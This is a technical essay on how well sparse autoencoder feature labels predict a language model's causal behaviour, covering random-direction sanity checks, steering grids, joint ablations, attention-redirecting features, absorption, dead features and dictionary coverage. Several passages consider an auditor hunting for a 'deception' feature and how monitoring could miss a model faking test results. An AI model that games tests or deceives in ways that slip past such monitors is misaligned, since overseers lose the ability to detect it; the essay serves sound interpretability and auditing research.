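If features with arbitrary directions got equally good labels, a good label score would be poor evidence that a feature plays any role in the model's computation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by restricting what an SAE could learn. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder directions. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

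The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. Their labels predicted firing with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. They also scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72. This test replaces the values of chosen features so that, for instance, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

These directions were less random than they sound. Let $r$ be the random starting direction, with length 1. A decoder direction at the limit of what the rule allows can be written as

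$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. If $v$ is the direction of some concept, then $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, a truly random direction would typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. So the soft-frozen decoder had plenty of room to learn.

The versions with fully fixed parts did worse on several measures. At one sparsity level, an ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen one explained 79%, compared with 58% for the fixed-decoder version and 60% for the fixed-encoder version. The fixed-decoder version scored 0.57–0.62 on causal editing. In the fixed-encoder version, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7.

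The soft-frozen SAEs had high label scores because these scores depend on the encoder, which was fully trained. The SAEs could therefore learn recognisable firing patterns while their decoder directions stayed fairly close to random. This matters to auditors because a feature can have an excellent example label even when training could make only limited changes to its decoder direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE's reconstruction score therefore isn't enough to show that its individual features are the ones the model uses.

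A trained dictionary does beat a random one on a stricter naming test. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used SAE features to summarise clinical-trial plans. A language model named each feature, and a second one used the name to pick out the passages on which the feature was active. Shen kept a name only if these guesses correlated at 0.7 or higher with the feature's actual activation. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) passed. The share of features that could be named was roughly half as large with a random dictionary.

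The two results are compatible. Korznikov and colleagues compared average accuracy on a test where half the texts were random and didn't activate the feature, which makes high scores easier to get. Shen counted how many features scored above a high threshold. On a balanced test with equal error rates for both kinds of text, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy of 85%. Shen's random dictionary could also presumably learn less than the soft-frozen SAEs. So trained features are easier to name than random ones, but a good average label score is weak evidence of this.

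Unlike the two naming tests, Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures what features do to the model's output. Features from a trained SAE in Gemma 2 9B scored clearly higher than features from an SAE with random directions. The random features' effects couldn't be described even in late layers, where the trained features scored best. This is better evidence that trained features have meaningful effects than any label score based on when features fire. But the labels in that test came from the effects, so the result doesn't show that examples would have predicted those effects.

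### When the examples do predict the effect

Examples are most likely to be a good guide when a feature activates on text about a subject and also promotes text about it, and the auditor only needs to know what that subject is. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best-known case, and 41% of the pairs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues sorted were similar in this way. Examples are a less reliable guide to which words the feature will make the model produce.

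Features that respond to a single word should be the easiest to label. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 364 features in GPT-2 small whose activation came almost entirely from one word and its variants. These were about 0.1% of the model's features, and 91% of them were in the first layer. For 89% of such features, the word that activated them most was also at the top of their vocabulary projection, compared with 12% for other features. However, the automated label contained the word in only 64% of cases.

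A feature's strongest-activating examples can match its projection even when steering with the feature doesn't produce the expected output. The "primary" feature had such a match, but steering with it made the model write "school". Arad and colleagues describe features with this match as having high input scores, and early-layer features with high input scores were usually poor at steering.

Cho and colleagues therefore also ran ablations. To compare different kinds of SAE, they chose new features whose decoder directions pointed distinctly towards a single token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input). They measured how ablating each feature changed its token's logit, and ablated random features with similar activations as a control. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating the single-token features lowered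 their tokens' logits significantly more than ablating the controls did.

The label "the word X" usually predicts the direction of the effect on X, but the effect is often small. Ablating features that respond to ordinary nouns lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.063. If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of the word by $e^{-0.063}$, a reduction of about 6%. For features that respond to numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

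The measurement is also narrow. A feature for "school" fires on the word "school", and the researchers measured the logit at that position, where the model is predicting the next token, so they tested whether the feature makes a second "school" more likely straight after the first. This is good evidence about the feature's effect on the output at that position, but it doesn't establish that the feature is why the model mentions schools in the first place. The researchers also chose features by their decoder directions, which could have favoured ones that affect the token. When they compared these features with controls that had similar alignment to an embedding, the result remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

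In two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, ablating late-layer features changed the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating early-layer features, but ablating early-layer features disrupted the following layers more. This supports the view that early features with low output scores can still matter, even though they don't simply boost their own tokens.

Arad and colleagues found some features with high scores for both input and output, but steering with them often made the model write words that commonly appear next to the expected one. A feature that fires on "contact", and has "contact" at the top of its projection, made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another, for "mission", produced "statement". The example label was right about the general subject in both cases, but an auditor who counted the word "contact" in the steered text could have concluded that the feature had no effect.

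A causal result can also depend on which dictionary the auditor uses. After ablating single-token features, Cho and colleagues checked whether the token's rank, as read from that layer, stayed within twice its original value. It did for 62–71% of the features in three dictionaries for Gemma 2, and for 96–98% in two dictionaries from the LlamaScope set, where other active features apparently made up for the missing one. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the dictionaries were trained. But the LlamaScope dictionaries were for different models, and a Gemma Scope dictionary for the smaller Gemma 3 1B reached 91%, so the model could account for some of the difference.

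An auditor who switches to another dictionary should repeat the ablations, even for a feature with the same label. Repeating them for a shortlist takes little computation. A projection needs one matrix multiplication, and an output score needs one run of the model. Guo and colleagues found that a gradient usually gives the right direction for an ablation's effect. The ablation should use prompts on which the model shows the behaviour in question, because the model may not use the feature on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience,".

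## Effects that change with strength, context and other features

A feature's label implies that it does much the same thing wherever it fires, but a single ablation tests only one text and one activation. Although the feature always writes along the same decoder direction $d_i$, its effect on the output can vary, because the later layers are nonlinear and combine $d_i$ with everything else in the residual stream.

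### One feature at several strengths

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this covers only one cell of what they call a *steering grid*. The grid's columns are different strengths, and its rows are the feature alone, several features together, and a random direction.

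Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples typically began with something like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They scaled its decoder direction to length 1 and added $c$ times that direction to the residual stream at every token. For each of five values of $c$, they collected 96 answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?".

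| Strength $c$ | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of vocabulary, relative to $c=0$ | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with varied wording and no repeated five-word phrase | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

If the feature's role were to produce disclaimers, amplifying it shouldn't remove them. At +500, the model instead often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. At +1000, the disclaimer rate was 0%, but the writing was no longer coherent, so this result is poor evidence of a second role.

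Even at +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, which is why Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the switch only partly clean on Qwen. A standard check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and for words or characters repeated back to back, flagged none of the 96.

Two comparison features show why coherence matters. For the feature labelled "humans creating art", the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% at baseline and 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7% at +1000. For the feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share was 48.6% at baseline, 51.4% at +500 and 1.4% at +1000. However, 88.9% of this feature's answers at +1000 were loops or nonsense, so the drop is not good evidence that the feature's effect reversed.

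The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, for a feature labelled as disclaimers and comparisons with humans. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share using a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary was about as varied as normal. But 61.1% of answers had both the new voice and a disclaimer, so "switch" is a bit strong. The new voice appeared only when the researchers pushed against the feature's direction. Amplifying the feature by 100 or 200 left the disclaimer rate unchanged.

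A poor label may explain part of the mismatch on Qwen. The researchers gave four of the feature's strongest examples to two independent runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. If the feature were labeled "introspective reflection", a contemplative voice at +500 would be much less surprising.

It isn't known how common such switches are. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance, and the only feature it flagged was producing repetitive text. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature itself. The researchers attribute the null result to the narrow range of strengths at which Qwen stays coherent, since its text is usually already repetitive at the strengths that change its style.

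### Side effects of steering

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues had already found that steering works only within limits in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Following up the Golden Gate Bridge experiments, they tested whether steering could reduce social biases. The study covered 29 features related to bias, according to the summary *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*. There was a "sweet spot" of moderate steering strengths, outside which the model's capabilities declined. Some features also had effects that the texts activating them didn't suggest.

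The side effects varied. A feature for neutrality reduced bias in nine social dimensions without making the text noticeably worse. But *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar side effects when steering a model to refuse harmful requests. The model also refused harmless ones and scored lower on factual and reasoning tests.

Steering can reduce a model's general ability, which complicates any audit that uses it to confirm a feature's label. Suppose an auditor amplifies an "honesty" feature and the model stops carrying out a deceptive plan. The change may have made the model more honest or too incompetent to follow the plan. Testing the model's ordinary abilities at the same steering strength would help distinguish these explanations.

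### Features that cover for one another

Ablating features one at a time can miss a role that several of them share. Suppose three features each have an activation of 1 and the output depends on the largest:

$$F = \max(f_1, f_2, f_3)$$

Ablating any one leaves $F$ at 1, so each seems to do nothing. Ablating all three takes $F$ to 0.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for this pattern with the disclaimer feature and two others in Qwen, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". With any one of them suppressed at −500, the model could still do ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. With all three suppressed at −500, its answers often kept their outline but contained invented words. One recipe was headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", and an explanation of a car engine kept repeating "high-pressure".

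However, three pushes add up to a bigger push. The cosine similarities between the three directions are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

The joint push therefore had a size of about 956, nearly twice that of a push along a single feature at −500. To control for this, the researchers compared it with pushes of about 1,000 along the philosophy feature alone and along 50 random directions. All three changed the residual stream by a similar amount, making it 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and turning it by the same angle. If only the amount of distortion mattered, they should have done similar damage.

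They also tried five sets of three unrelated features, chosen because they were active on ordinary tasks. To compare the results, they counted answers containing made-up codes in place of real content:

| Direction of the push | Size | Answers with made-up codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 956 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
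| Five unrelated sets of three features | 943–964 | 0 of 360 |

At least three of the six answers flagged for random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)", so the made-up codes seem specific to these three features. But the three features caused less damage by the standard check, which found broken text in 4.2% of their answers, compared with 8.5% for random directions and 8.3–54.2% for the unrelated sets.

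Results from other models leave it unclear how much of the damage comes from combining features and how much from the overall size of the intervention. In Gemma, amplifying three features together at +200 broke 58.3% of answers to ordinary tasks. One of those features alone broke none at +200 but 38.9% at +400, a somewhat larger intervention than the joint one. In Llama 3.1 8B, joint suppression broke 20.8% and suppressing a single feature at about the same overall size broke 12.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Random directions of matching size broke 1.7% in Gemma and none in Llama. The evidence that learned directions do different damage from random ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that three features together do something a single feature can't.

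Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the three Qwen features are jointly necessary for writing with real content. They chose features that were more active on introspective answers than on recipes and car repairs. If a feature barely fires on a recipe, the model can't be relying on it much there, and a push of −500 adds a large signal that is normally absent.

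Ablating active features gives stronger evidence for shared roles. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that fired on at least 90% of the examples of a task. In one task, the prompt pairs lists of random words with labels, and the model has to give the right label for a new list. Ablating nine such features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average.

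They repeated this for four tasks and three kinds of SAE. The chosen set did more damage than the controls in all 12 combinations, although the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. They don't claim that every feature in a set matters individually. An auditor who ablates one deception feature and sees no change should therefore try ablating it with related features before concluding that it plays no role.

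### One feature in many contexts

Hoang and colleagues' main question was whether a single feature has the same effect each time it fires. They ablated each feature on up to 64 texts where it was active and recorded the change in every token's logit. Call the list of changes on text $a$ $\Delta_a$. With $n$ texts, the average similarity between the changes is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \frac{\Delta_a \cdot \Delta_b}{\lVert\Delta_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_b\rVert}$$

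If $C$ is close to 1, the feature moves the logits in the same direction every time, even if by different amounts. A value near zero is harder to interpret, because a feature that moved the logits one way on 32 texts and exactly the opposite way on the other 32 would have a $C$ of about −0.02. The researchers therefore also tested for opposite effects, for several clusters of effects, and for effects that vary within a few dimensions.

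They compared two groups of features. *Value-like* features help the model recall a fixed fact, here the country a city is in. *Pointer-like* features support an operation whose answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. The table combines the three kinds of SAE and leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable texts.

| Pattern of effects across texts | Pointer-like features | Value-like features |
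|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Opposite directions or separate clusters | 0 | 26 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern met the criteria | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Only about 1% of the pointer-like features and 0.2% of the value-like ones had a single shared direction. This is expected for pointer-like features, because a feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its role is consistent, but the role is an operation, so neither a list of promoted tokens nor a single steering direction would describe it well.

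The result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the similarity score covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a feature raises the logit of "France" by 1 on every text, and also shifts each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 other logits by about 0.01 in a pattern that changes from text to text. The small shifts have a combined squared length of about 25.6, compared with 1 for the consistent effect. The average similarity would be about $1/(1+25.6) \approx 0.04$, so the feature would count as inconsistent even though "promotes France" describes its effect well.

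The study also used one layer of one small model, and most features fell into the last category, for which the researchers make no claim about the pattern. Still, it shows that a feature's effect on one prompt may not carry over to another. An auditor who cares about one behaviour can measure $F$ for that behaviour on many prompts and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

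Testing a feature on many prompts doesn't help much if the auditor reports only the average effect. Suppose ablating a feature makes a model more honest by 1 point on 70 prompts and less honest by 1 point on 30. The average is a gain of 0.4 points, so the label "promotes deception" would seem to have passed a causal test, even though it gets the direction of the effect wrong on 30 of the 100 prompts.

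The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In one, which used the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Makelov and colleagues, one SAE feature seemed important on average across the whole dataset. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to".

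In the other case, researchers steered a model's answers about gun rights. As they increased the steering strength, the average answer shifted smoothly, but a significant share of individual examples moved the opposite way. They used a general steering direction instead of an SAE feature, and the note doesn't estimate how common the problem is. It mainly recommends reporting the variance along with the average. A plot of the individual effects would be even more useful to an auditor, because a few extreme values can produce a large variance even when the examples don't really split into opposing groups.

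### Features that redirect attention

Some features may have most of their effect without promoting any recognisable set of tokens. An *attention layer* uses several *heads* to move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* from each token up to that point. The better a key matches, the more the head reads from that key's token. A feature can therefore change the output by changing where a head reads from. Neither its strongest examples nor its vocabulary projection would show this.

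Liu and Deng looked for such features using only the weights of the model and the SAE. They converted each decoder direction into the query $q_i$ and key $k_i$ it would produce in a head of the next layer. The match between feature $i$ as a query and feature $j$ as a key is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions in the head. They then turned these scores into simulated shares of attention. A feature counted as a *query specialist* if at least one head gave over 95% of the feature's attention to just ten others. It counted as a *key hub* if the ten features attending to it most gave it over 25% of their attention on average. They also counted the features whose decoder direction promotes a coherent set of tokens.

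| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs | Features promoting coherent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% | 20.8% |

Only about a fifth to a quarter of the features had an effect that could be read clearly from their top tokens. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose. Lowering the threshold for query specialists from 95% to 25% raises the Llama figure to 28.8%. The simulation also makes each feature compete with the whole dictionary, although only a small fraction of the dictionary is active on a real token. The figures are therefore better read as counts of features that could redirect attention, rather than features that usually do.

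Liu and Deng then ablated up to 100 specialists per layer on the text that activated each one most. In 93–100% of pairs for query specialists and 88–98% for key hubs, this changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than ablating a control feature did. Some of this difference probably comes from the choice of text. The controls fired on the same token and had decoder directions of similar length, but the researchers didn't match their activations to those of the specialists, which were at their peak. They also didn't measure whether the model's answer changed, and it could stay the same if other heads supplied the same information.

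### Effects that come several tokens later

A feature's main effect can also appear after the token on which it fires. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) found an example using CircuitLens, a tool that estimates how much a feature contributed to each of the next 15 tokens the model writes. They applied it to *transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer's neurons compute.

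One feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "on" and certain verbs. Its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". After "A new mechanism of tunnelling at macroscopic distances is proposed", for instance, it contributed to "based on" in the next sentence. Its strongest examples would instead suggest a label about prepositions or verbs.

Such features are probably a minority. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give no overall count, but they found that early layers rarely contributed directly to the output. Deeper layers mostly influenced the first token written, though they also affected longer phrases. An ablation that measures only the next token would miss part of the effect on those phrases. Tracing 15 tokens for 1,000 features takes about 12 extra hours on one GPU, which is practical for a shortlist but slow for a dictionary of millions.

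CircuitLens holds the attention patterns fixed when it calculates a feature's contribution, so it leaves out any effect the feature has by redirecting attention. An auditor can capture both kinds of effect by ablating the feature and letting the model write a full answer, but this takes many samples because the answers vary randomly.

### The objection that extreme steering is unrealistic

A defender of labels can reply that strange behaviour under extreme steering is weak evidence about normal operation. Such activations never occurred in training, so a feature could have one consistent role at ordinary strengths and still produce nonsense, or a different voice, at 50 times those strengths.

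This is a strong reply to the Qwen results. While the model was writing, its residual stream had an average length of about 840, so a push of 1,000 was larger than the average residual stream itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared average activations on philosophical and ordinary answers, and no feature differed by more than about 32. Activations on individual tokens can be well above the average, and the comparison assumes decoder directions of about length 1. Even so, +500 is probably far outside the disclaimer feature's normal range. The made-up codes in the recipes came from a similarly large push. The Gemma result holds up somewhat better, because the push was about a quarter of the length of the residual stream and the text stayed coherent.

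The reply doesn't apply to the evidence from ablations, which has other weaknesses but doesn't rely on unrealistic strengths. Hoang and colleagues removed features at their natural activations, and the effects still varied from text to text. Liu and Deng did the same when they tested attention, and CircuitLens also uses natural activations.

The reply also counts against some of the best-known evidence for labels, such as the Golden Gate Bridge result at ten times the feature's maximum. If results at such strengths can't refute a label for a feature's normal role, they can't confirm it either. An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by steering only between zero and the highest activation the feature reaches on real text. Many features may have no visible effect in that range, since Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond it. In that case, ablating a group of related features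 on prompts where they are active is likely to be more informative than turning one of them up further.

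## How a concept the model has can be missing from the dictionary

Before auditors can test the causal role of a deception feature, they have to find one. The search can fail even when the model represents the concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the size of a dictionary, but the number of features in the model is unknown. Some concepts get no feature of their own in the dictionary, and others get one that does not activate when the concept is present.

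### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested the coverage of their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on families of concepts with known members, such as the world's major cities. They tested each member in three steps:

1. They gave the model a prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token.
2. They took the five most active features and had Claude write a label for each.
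3. A person read the five labels and judged whether any of them specifically named the concept as the most important part of the feature.

A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't count. One about such physicists, "especially" Feynman, just barely did.

Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But even in the dictionary of 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had found.

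The true coverage could be somewhat higher than 60%, because the test could have missed a borough's feature that ranked sixth or had a poor label. But the test was easier than an audit, because the researchers knew which words would make the model represent the concept. An auditor often can't write a prompt that is sure to make a model represent the concept of deceiving its user.

The researchers then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They took 100–200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each word appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Common concepts usually had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having one was slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of features that fired at least once in a sample of ten million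 tokens. Features that never fired in the sample counted as "dead". The rule gives these approximate thresholds:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

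The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but its threshold was only about 11 times lower, because so many of its features were dead.

For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the rule implies a dictionary with about a billion live features, about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the features were still dead, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total. Training it would also take more text. If an SAE needs some fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of features.

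This is an extrapolation from three dictionaries and a few hundred concrete nouns. It is also hard to apply to behaviour, because you can't search for a word to count how often training text involves misleading someone. Still, a dictionary is probably least likely to have a feature for a concept that seldom came up in its training data.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

A concept can lack its own feature and still be present in the reconstructed activations. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. Together, these would specify New York City. An auditor who searched the labels for "New York City" would find nothing and could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the concept.

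Larger dictionaries can have the opposite problem, in which narrow features replace a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards fewer active features, so it favours the nine-feature dictionary, which has no feature for "blue".

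Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations like this by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE represented each direction using about four of its 2,304 features. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only the labels of a feature's parts, picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

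However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Much of a feature's direction may therefore be specific to that feature, so the result doesn't show that "Einstein" is just a sum of general concepts.

A large dictionary could split deception into narrower features, such as bluffing at cards or hiding a fault from a buyer, and an auditor who searches the labels for the word "deception" might find none of them. Templeton and colleagues saw a single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Searching dictionaries of several sizes gives the auditor a better chance of finding either the general feature or the narrower ones.

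### Absorption

Splitting a concept into several features does little harm if an auditor can easily find them all. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", which together cover the whole concept.

*Absorption* is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists and seems to work. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by the direction $s$ and the word "short" by the direction $h$, where both have length 1 and are at right angles. Its activations are $s + h$ on "short" and just $s$ on other words starting with S. Here are two dictionaries that rebuild these activations perfectly:

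| | Decoder directions | Features that fire on "short" | Sparsity penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $s$ and $h$ | Both | $2\lambda$ |
| Absorbing | $s$ and $s + h$ | Only the second | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

The penalties are the same on every other word, so training favours the absorbing dictionary. The first feature stays inactive on "short" if its encoder direction is $s - h$, because the dot product of that direction with the activations is 1 on other S words but $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short".

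The first feature's strongest examples would all be words starting with S. The label "starts with S" would fit every one, and an auditor reading them would see no sign that "short" was missing.

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they were active independently of one another. When one feature could be active only if another was, the SAE learned a general feature that did not activate when the specific one did, and a specific feature that had absorbed the general feature's direction.

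They then found a real case in Gemma 2 2B by asking the model for the first letters of words. One feature identified words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A different feature, which responds to forms of the word "short", activated instead. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream.

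Ablating the feature that would be labeled "the word 'short'" affected the model's answer about the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of this feature's direction that lay along "starts with S", ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from this feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

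First letters are an unusually simple example, and the study doesn't establish how often a concept like deception is absorbed in the same way. But deception comes in different kinds, and this structure causes absorption. A "deception" feature could fire on most lies but not when a model fakes a test result, because a narrower feature for faking test results had absorbed the general direction. An auditor who monitored only the general feature would miss the faked results. Ablating that feature on those texts would also have no effect, which could be mistaken for evidence that deception wasn't involved.

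### Features that seem dead

A feature that counts as dead, and so has no examples to label, may only be rare. Take a feature that fires on average once in 12 million tokens, around the threshold for Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. If its firings are independent, the chance that it never fires in ten million tokens is

$$e^{-10/12} \approx 0.43$$

Some of the 65% of features that seemed dead in that dictionary may therefore have been live features for rare concepts.

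Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether they could revive dead features in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 1,850 features that had never fired on the text used by Neuronpedia. For each one, they found the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses and used them to write prompts that might activate it. The prompts included 150 sentences written by a language model and 1,450 sequences of randomly combined tokens. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt made it fire.

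The prompts revived 62% of the features trained on the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those trained on the output of MLP layers (the layers that contain the neurons). One revived feature promoted words about games and players. It fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and steering with it made the model write about games. An auditor searching labels made from examples could not have found this feature.

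This is strong evidence that many residual-stream features called dead can fire, but weaker evidence that they represent concepts the auditor would otherwise miss. Only 12% of the revived features fired on a sentence written by the language model, while 73% fired on a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and one other token. A model's activations on such a short prompt may differ from those on ordinary text, so these features might still never fire in real use. Vocabulary projection still lets an auditor label dead features with little compute, and those with worrying labels would be worth testing on longer, more natural prompts.

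### A matching feature that never fires

A feature can also match a concept's direction almost perfectly and never fire for it, as in a toy model of opposite pairs built by Bal, an independent researcher. In compressing 32 concepts into eight dimensions, the model dropped ten.

Two matched features in the better of the two SAEs were useless for monitoring their concepts, because neither activated on any of the 500 samples containing its concept. They were still very good for steering. When Bal pushed along their directions with the right sign, the intended output rose 203 times as much as the average change in the other outputs for one feature, and 310 times as much for the other.

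Better training wouldn't fix this. The SAE had learned one feature for each line shared by two concepts. The more accurately it learned the line, the better the feature seemed to match both concepts, even though the feature fired for only one of them.

How often this happens is much less certain. For the deliberately poor SAE, the figure fell from 17 in 22 to 3 in 18 after Bal retrained it with settings that made the results reproducible and counted only close matches. Real language models may also have few pairs of concepts that are such exact opposites.

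Bal also looked for 83 concepts in a public dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a feature whose cosine similarity with the concept's estimated direction was at least 0.5. One feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary may lack separate features for these eight, but Bal estimated each concept's direction from just 16 prompts, so poor estimates could also explain the result.

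An auditor who has found a feature by its direction can easily check for this problem by running the encoder on texts that contain the concept and seeing whether the feature fires.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries failed to reconstruct up to 35% of the variance in the activations. That variance remains in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, which an auditor can't see by reading features.

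Some of this error comes from whole concepts that the dictionary is missing. Leask and colleagues showed this by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If a feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, it probably carries information that dictionary was missing. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the new feature adds it a second time.

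They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger one, 657 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". The average squared error depended on whether this feature was active:

| Dictionary | Error when "make sure" is inactive | Error when "make sure" is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 features | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
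| 1,536 features | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Both dictionaries had higher error when the feature was active, but the increase was twice as large in the dictionary that lacked the feature. Leask and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 features.

These dictionaries are tiny, and the error did shrink as the researchers made them larger. At 98,304 features it was 1.14, compared with 2.72 at 768. But a low average error says very little about rare concepts. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 5 to the activations on one token in a million. If the dictionary misses it completely, the average squared error rises by only

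$$\frac{5^2}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000025$$

No one would notice that in an error of 1.14, even though the dictionary had lost the whole concept.

Ablations normally leave the error in place, so if part of a concept is in the error, the model can keep using that part even after an auditor has ablated every feature with a relevant label.

### The layer, the training text and the version of the model

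Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected to find abstract features there, and working with the residual stream takes less compute than working with the MLP layers. But a dictionary for the middle layer can't contain a concept that the model computes only in later layers.
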